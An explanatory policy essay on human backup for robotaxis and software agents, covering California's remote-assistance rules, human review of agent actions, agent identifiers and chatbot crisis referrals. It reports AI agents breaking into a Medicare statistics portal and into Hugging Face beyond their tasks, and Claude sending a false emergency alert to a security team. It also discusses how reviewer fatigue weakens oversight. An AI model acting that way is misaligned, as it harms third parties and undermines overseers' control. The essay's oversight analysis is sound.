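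California puts most of the duties on the manufacturer, which its rules define as the maker or installer of the self-driving technology. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a remote assistant to be the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee, to hold a valid driving licence, and to have training and certification for each type of request. The manufacturer must explain to the department how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have on duty. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services, and also requires the manufacturer to prove it can pay damages for collisions.

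The rules would therefore allow a shared centre, as long as each manufacturer accepted the centre's staff as its own contractors or designees. But the permit belongs to the manufacturer, so if a centre served ten manufacturers and trained its assistants badly, the department would have to act through all ten. If the centre had its own permit, the department could deal with the problem once.

The licence rule is looser than Senator Markey wants. Manufacturers must record which jurisdiction issued each assistant's licence, which suggests that a foreign licence may be enough. The rules are much stricter for remote drivers, who must have held a licence for three years and had no drink-driving conviction for ten. California, like SAE, counts recognising objects as part of driving, so a lawyer could argue that an assistant who answers a question like the one in Austin is a remote driver. The department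 would probably disagree, but the wording could lead to an expensive legal dispute after a serious crash.

California's clearest improvement is the emergency line. Staff who can see what the vehicle is doing must answer within 30 seconds, and someone must be able to immobilise the vehicle or move it as an official directs. The duty applies whenever the vehicles are on the road, and a blackout like San Francisco's will show whether it can be met.

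Since July, California police have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that what happens after a violation matters more than whether the company pays a fine. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can now limit a company's fleet size, speed, operating area or operation in bad weather. A limit on fleet size would cost a growing company far more than any traffic fine.

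### The number that all seven companies kept secret

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance and how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None gave a figure. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Motional and Zoox gave no particular reason for omitting it. Nuro said that disclosing details of its operations could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information, and Tesla cited trade secrets.

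May Mobility and Waymo argued their case at more length. May Mobility wrote that its rate keeps changing as its technology improves, and that companies measure these things differently, so comparisons could mislead people. Waymo wrote that competitors could use the figures to judge its engineering progress and growth plans. It also called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone replies.

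Waymo is right that the raw number of requests could mislead. Suppose company A's cars make 100 requests per 1,000 miles and resolve 95 of them before a person replies. Company B's cars make only ten requests over the same distance, but wait for an answer every time. A appears to need ten times as much help as B, but its cars depend on a person's answer half as often.

But the same letter undermines Waymo's claim that the number is not material. Waymo tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. Anyone assessing whether its human backup could cope with the next blackout needs the same information. The trade-secret argument is stronger, especially for detailed and recent figures. A regulator could reduce the harm by collecting the details confidentially and publishing a few totals several months later. May Mobility's complaint about inconsistent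 measures supports a standard definition, which a regulator could write.

Senator Markey also asked for a description of every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. On 17 February, five weeks after its car passed the bus, Waymo declined, calling the information confidential. The NTSB published its account on 3 March. May Mobility referred the senator to a federal database of crash reports, which would not normally include an event like the one in Austin because there was no collision. Motional said it had never had such a crash or near miss.

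A useful public report would include how many requests left a vehicle waiting, how long it waited, and what share of answers later turned out to be wrong. Waiting times should cover the worst hour as well as the typical one, because a vehicle stuck waiting in that hour can block an ambulance. If a fleet makes 1,000 requests in a day, and 950 get an answer in ten seconds while 50 wait 20 minutes during a power failure, the median wait is still ten seconds.

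These figures would show how much a fleet relies on people and how well those people perform under pressure. They would not show which company's cars are safest, because a car can make a serious mistake without requesting help, and a company that operates on difficult streets may need more help than one that avoids them. Collision records are a better measure of overall safety.

Error rates would be the hardest to collect, because someone has to check the answers. Waymo says in its letter that it regularly audits its assistants' work, and that the certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. It doesn't say how often the assistants are wrong. The Austin case is one known mistake, but outsiders can't calculate an error rate from it because they don't know how many questions about school buses the assistants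 had answered by then. Auditors like those Wansley proposes could estimate the rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers, including buses with their stop arms out, into an assistant's ordinary work.

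## Does the case extend to software agents?

A remote assistant for a robotaxi answers questions about a public street, which any trained driver can understand. Software agents, which do tasks with little supervision, such as paying invoices or writing code, also pass decisions to people, but those decisions vary much more.

Most cases in which a software agent needs a human are routine approvals inside a company. For example, an accounting agent prepares to pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed, and an employee has to approve the payment. Other cases involve harm to an outsider, as when an agent breaks into another organisation's computer and the victim needs to reach whoever runs the agent. Sometimes the user is in danger, as when someone tells a chatbot late at night that they no longer want to live. A shared service could do much more for the victim and the chatbot user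 than for the accounts department.

### Why outsiders can't approve the invoice

A software agent might refer an invoice to a person because the supplier's bank details have changed. The new details might be genuine, or a thief might have sent them. An employee of the paying company can look up the contract, read the earlier emails and phone a known contact at the supplier. A reviewer at a shared centre would see a name, an amount and an account number, which is not enough to decide.

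The company could give the centre access to its files, but then strangers could read its contracts and customer data. A centre that could approve payments for hundreds of companies would also be an obvious target for thieves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers need both the understanding to see when to step in and the power to do it. It warns that people who have responsibility without that power create only an illusion of control. An outside reviewer with an "approve" button and no access to the files would be an example.

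The number of decisions is a separate problem. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take an action every 30 seconds, and a person needs a minute to check each action. Checking all 400 actions a minute without slowing the agents would take 400 reviewers, two for every agent. If each agent stopped until it got an answer, about 133 reviewers would be enough, but the agents would spend two-thirds of their time waiting.

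Experts from AI companies, governments and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that people can't approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. They recommended human decisions at set points, chosen based on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. A company can relax these checks as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's framework for agents lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. The invoice would probably meet the first three.

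If only one action in 200 needs a person, the offered load in the example falls from 400 to two, and the staffing rule used earlier for remote assistants gives five reviewers. Ten such companies would need 50 reviewers if each hired its own, but 29 if they shared a pool. This saving assumes that any reviewer can judge any company's invoices.

Software could take over more of the checking. An automated checker can examine every action without slowing the agent much, and it can run inside the company's systems, so nobody outside sees the files. Several companies could buy the same checker, as they buy the same accounting software. Each company would still need to supply its own rules, and a checker that used the same AI model as the agent might make the same mistakes.

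### Do reviewers get worse at the job?

Even a well-informed employee may review badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They describe approval fatigue, in which a reviewer who sees one harmless request after another stops reading closely. Seeing the agent's recommendation first also makes the reviewer more likely to agree with it. The reviewer does less of the underlying work, too, and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and aircraft in 1983, calling it an irony of automation.

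Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users could also make the agents worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success. The training may then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

This position paper presents no new data, and the studies it cites support some parts of its argument better than others. In one study, experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. That is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they have lost any skill. Another study found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing essays is very different from reviewing payments.

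Anthropic's research on people using its agents found that experienced users let more actions through automatically than new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned when to pay attention, although we can't tell from this result whether they interrupted at the right moments. A better test would be to follow reviewers for several months and compare those who only approve an agent's work with those who also do some of it by hand.

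Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first point is right, and it makes overseeing agents harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The second point is stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one agent's typical mistakes may find that the next version makes different ones.

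Their remedies include breaks, task rotation, and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval. A shared centre could offer all three more easily than a small company. But its staff would approve actions all day without ever doing the work, so if Mitchell and colleagues are right, their skills would fade fastest.

Shared testing looks more promising. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. An outside firm could do this for many companies, for example by changing one digit of an account number. The software would block the false payment if the reviewer approved it. At two planted errors a day, a reviewer would face 40 in 20 working days, and one who caught 30 would have a measured success rate of 75 per cent, give or take about 13 points. The testers would need to know little about the business,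 because they would already know the right answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, so a company would have to decide in advance whether reviewers with poor scores would be given a rest or reprimanded.

### The Medicare portal

Approval rules also miss actions that nobody thought to require approval for. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending, a task most people would not consider high-stakes. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

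Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months later, in three stages.

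| Stage | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring by OpenAI, or traffic that identified its owner |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal duty to notify, with a deadline |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard | 9 days | A staffed contact point and clear rules for passing reports on |

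A common contact point would have helped only with the last stage, and perhaps not very much. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, so the message waited almost 36 hours. Services Australia also had a round-the-clock security centre, and a call to it might have saved most of that time. But those 36 hours were only about a sixth of the nine days. Staff took several more days to confirm the weakness existed. According to the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

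The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, helps explain the slow response. Australia had good procedures for malicious attacks, but they were not designed for an incident like this, and officials were unsure whether it was new. As a result, they did not consider the wider implications early. A shared contact point would therefore need a well-known address and staff who could recognise an unusual case and knew whom to tell.

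A notification duty would probably have saved more time. Suppose the law had required a first report within 72 hours of discovery. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A law could allow time to investigate by requiring a short warning first and the full account later.

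Even with that duty, the news would have arrived eight weeks after the breach, because the deadline would start only when OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report, so a notification duty works properly only if the law also requires companies to monitor what their agents do.

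In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but that did not create any duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. On 10 November the prime minister went further and promised compulsory breach reporting, independent checks on the most advanced models and a new safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

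### A number plate for agents

Software agents can be harder to trace than driverless cars. A car has a number plate and usually a company name on the door, but someone harmed by an agent may see only a series of requests from a rented server. In a 2025 paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues propose shared systems to address this and other problems.

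They use "infrastructure" to mean technical systems and common rules outside the agents that shape how agents interact with people, institutions and other agents. They compare it to the secure connections that online shopping depends on. It would link an action to a particular agent and to the person or company that is responsible for it. It would also shape what agents do, for example by giving their traffic a separate channel that a website can slow down or close. Finally, it would detect and repair harm, through incident reports and ways of undoing an agent's actions.

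An identifier, like a number plate, is useful only with a register of owners. The register should also list someone who can stop the agent at any hour. That person may not work for the company that built the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many hands" problem, in which different companies develop and deploy an agent and none is fully responsible for it. OpenAI both built and ran the Medicare agent, so that case was simpler than many will be.

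An identifier might not have helped Services Australia in June. The agency could have used its logs to trace the intrusion to OpenAI, but only once someone noticed it. Its staff apparently hadn't, since they later needed days to confirm that the portal was vulnerable. An identifier would probably have been more useful in July, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. A victim that notices an intrusion first can use an identifier to find out whom to call, but it depends on a duty to notify if only the deployer knows.

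An agent that can break into a portal may also be able to leave out its identifier. The deployer could prevent this by having its network, rather than the agent, sign everything the agent sends. Criminals would send unsigned traffic, so a website couldn't assume that every unsigned visitor was human. But the website could still treat signed agents differently, and a reputable company would have little excuse for not signing.

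Once the victim reaches the right company, someone must be able to stop the agent. California similarly requires robotaxi companies to be able to immobilise a car when an official asks. But an agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer could take money from one account without adding it to the other. Agents therefore need something like a minimal risk condition, finishing or reversing the current step before they stop. Some harm can't be reversed. OpenAI could have deleted the test file, but it couldn't undo the agent's reading of the program files.

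The contact desk should not be able to stop an agent on its own, because someone could then shut down a competitor's business with a false complaint. It could check that the complaint was plausible and pass it to the deployer, while the victim blocked the agent in the meantime. Agents should not have unrestricted access to the desk either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude offered to deliver products in person, and when someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team as though there were a real emergency. Thousands of such agents could send a contact desk as many false alarms as skiers' phones sent to 911.

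### When a chatbot user is in danger

People in distress already talk to chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week worldwide.

A general chatbot can respond kindly and give the number of a crisis line, but it can't call or text 911 or alert a dispatch centre, as a former dispatcher explains in Police1. If it could, the call might go to the wrong centre, because the chatbot often has no reliable location for the user. The dispatcher couldn't call back a user whose account has no phone number. The software could also send police to somebody's home if it mistook song lyrics or a dark joke for a suicide note.

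The dispatcher thinks the most realistic improvement is to put a counsellor between the chatbot and emergency services. The chatbot would offer to connect the user to the counsellor and, with permission, send the counsellor a short summary. The counsellor would then decide whether to keep talking, send a mobile crisis team or call 911. The private relay centres for satellite messages already do similar work. Users could also store a verified phone number, an address and emergency contacts in advance, which would solve much of the location problem for those who signed up.

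Some states already require companies that run AI companions to refer users at risk of suicide to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required these companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and make such referrals. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires them to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis line. From July 2027, they must also report their yearly number of referrals. California's law excludes bots used only for things like customer service, although their users can be in danger too.

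In the United States, most of these referrals lead to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. Like 911, it has one number and many local centres, with more than 200 for 988. The federal government and the states pay for it. A 2020 law lets states add a fee to phone bills, as they do for 911, but only a minority have done so. Neither New York's law nor California's requires chatbot companies to contribute.

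The line's capacity depends heavily on its funding. After a large increase in federal money, its average wait fell from more than two minutes in May 2022 to about 35 seconds in May 2023, even though it answered many more calls, texts and chats. It received more than 16 million contacts in its first three years, or about 100,000 a week.

A rough calculation shows how much chatbots could add to 988's workload. Suppose a sixth of those 1.2 million ChatGPT users were in the United States and one in ten of that group contacted 988 because of a referral. The line would receive 20,000 more contacts a week, raising its average volume by a fifth. At $50 each, these would cost $52 million a year, or about 40 cents for each American ChatGPT user. Both fractions and the $50 are invented, but the result suggests the expense would be large for the crisis lines and small for the companies.

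A levy based on the number of users would be a better way to collect that money than a charge per referral, which would give companies a reason to refer fewer people. The money would also have to be reserved for the crisis lines, because states have often diverted 911 fees to other uses.

### Which layers carry over from vehicles

The interface carries over best, while the case for sharing staff depends on the kind of escalation.

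| Layer | Routine approval | Harm to an outsider | User in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Common labels for risky actions would help, but each company sets its own limits | Shared identifiers and a standard incident report | A standard summary, sent with the user's consent |
| Routing | Within the company | A public register and a staffed contact desk | The crisis line's existing network |
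| Staff | The company's own, with outside testers | A small shared desk, while the deployer's engineers fix the problem | Crisis counsellors, who are already a shared service |
| Authority | The company | The deployer stops the agent, and the victim can block it | The user where possible, otherwise the counsellor and dispatcher |

Vehicle makers could share remote assistants if they were willing to pay for training on one another's systems. More training wouldn't let companies share the people who give software agents routine approvals, because those reviewers mostly need to know about the company, not the agent. Two companies could use the same accounting agent from the same maker and still need different people to approve the invoices.
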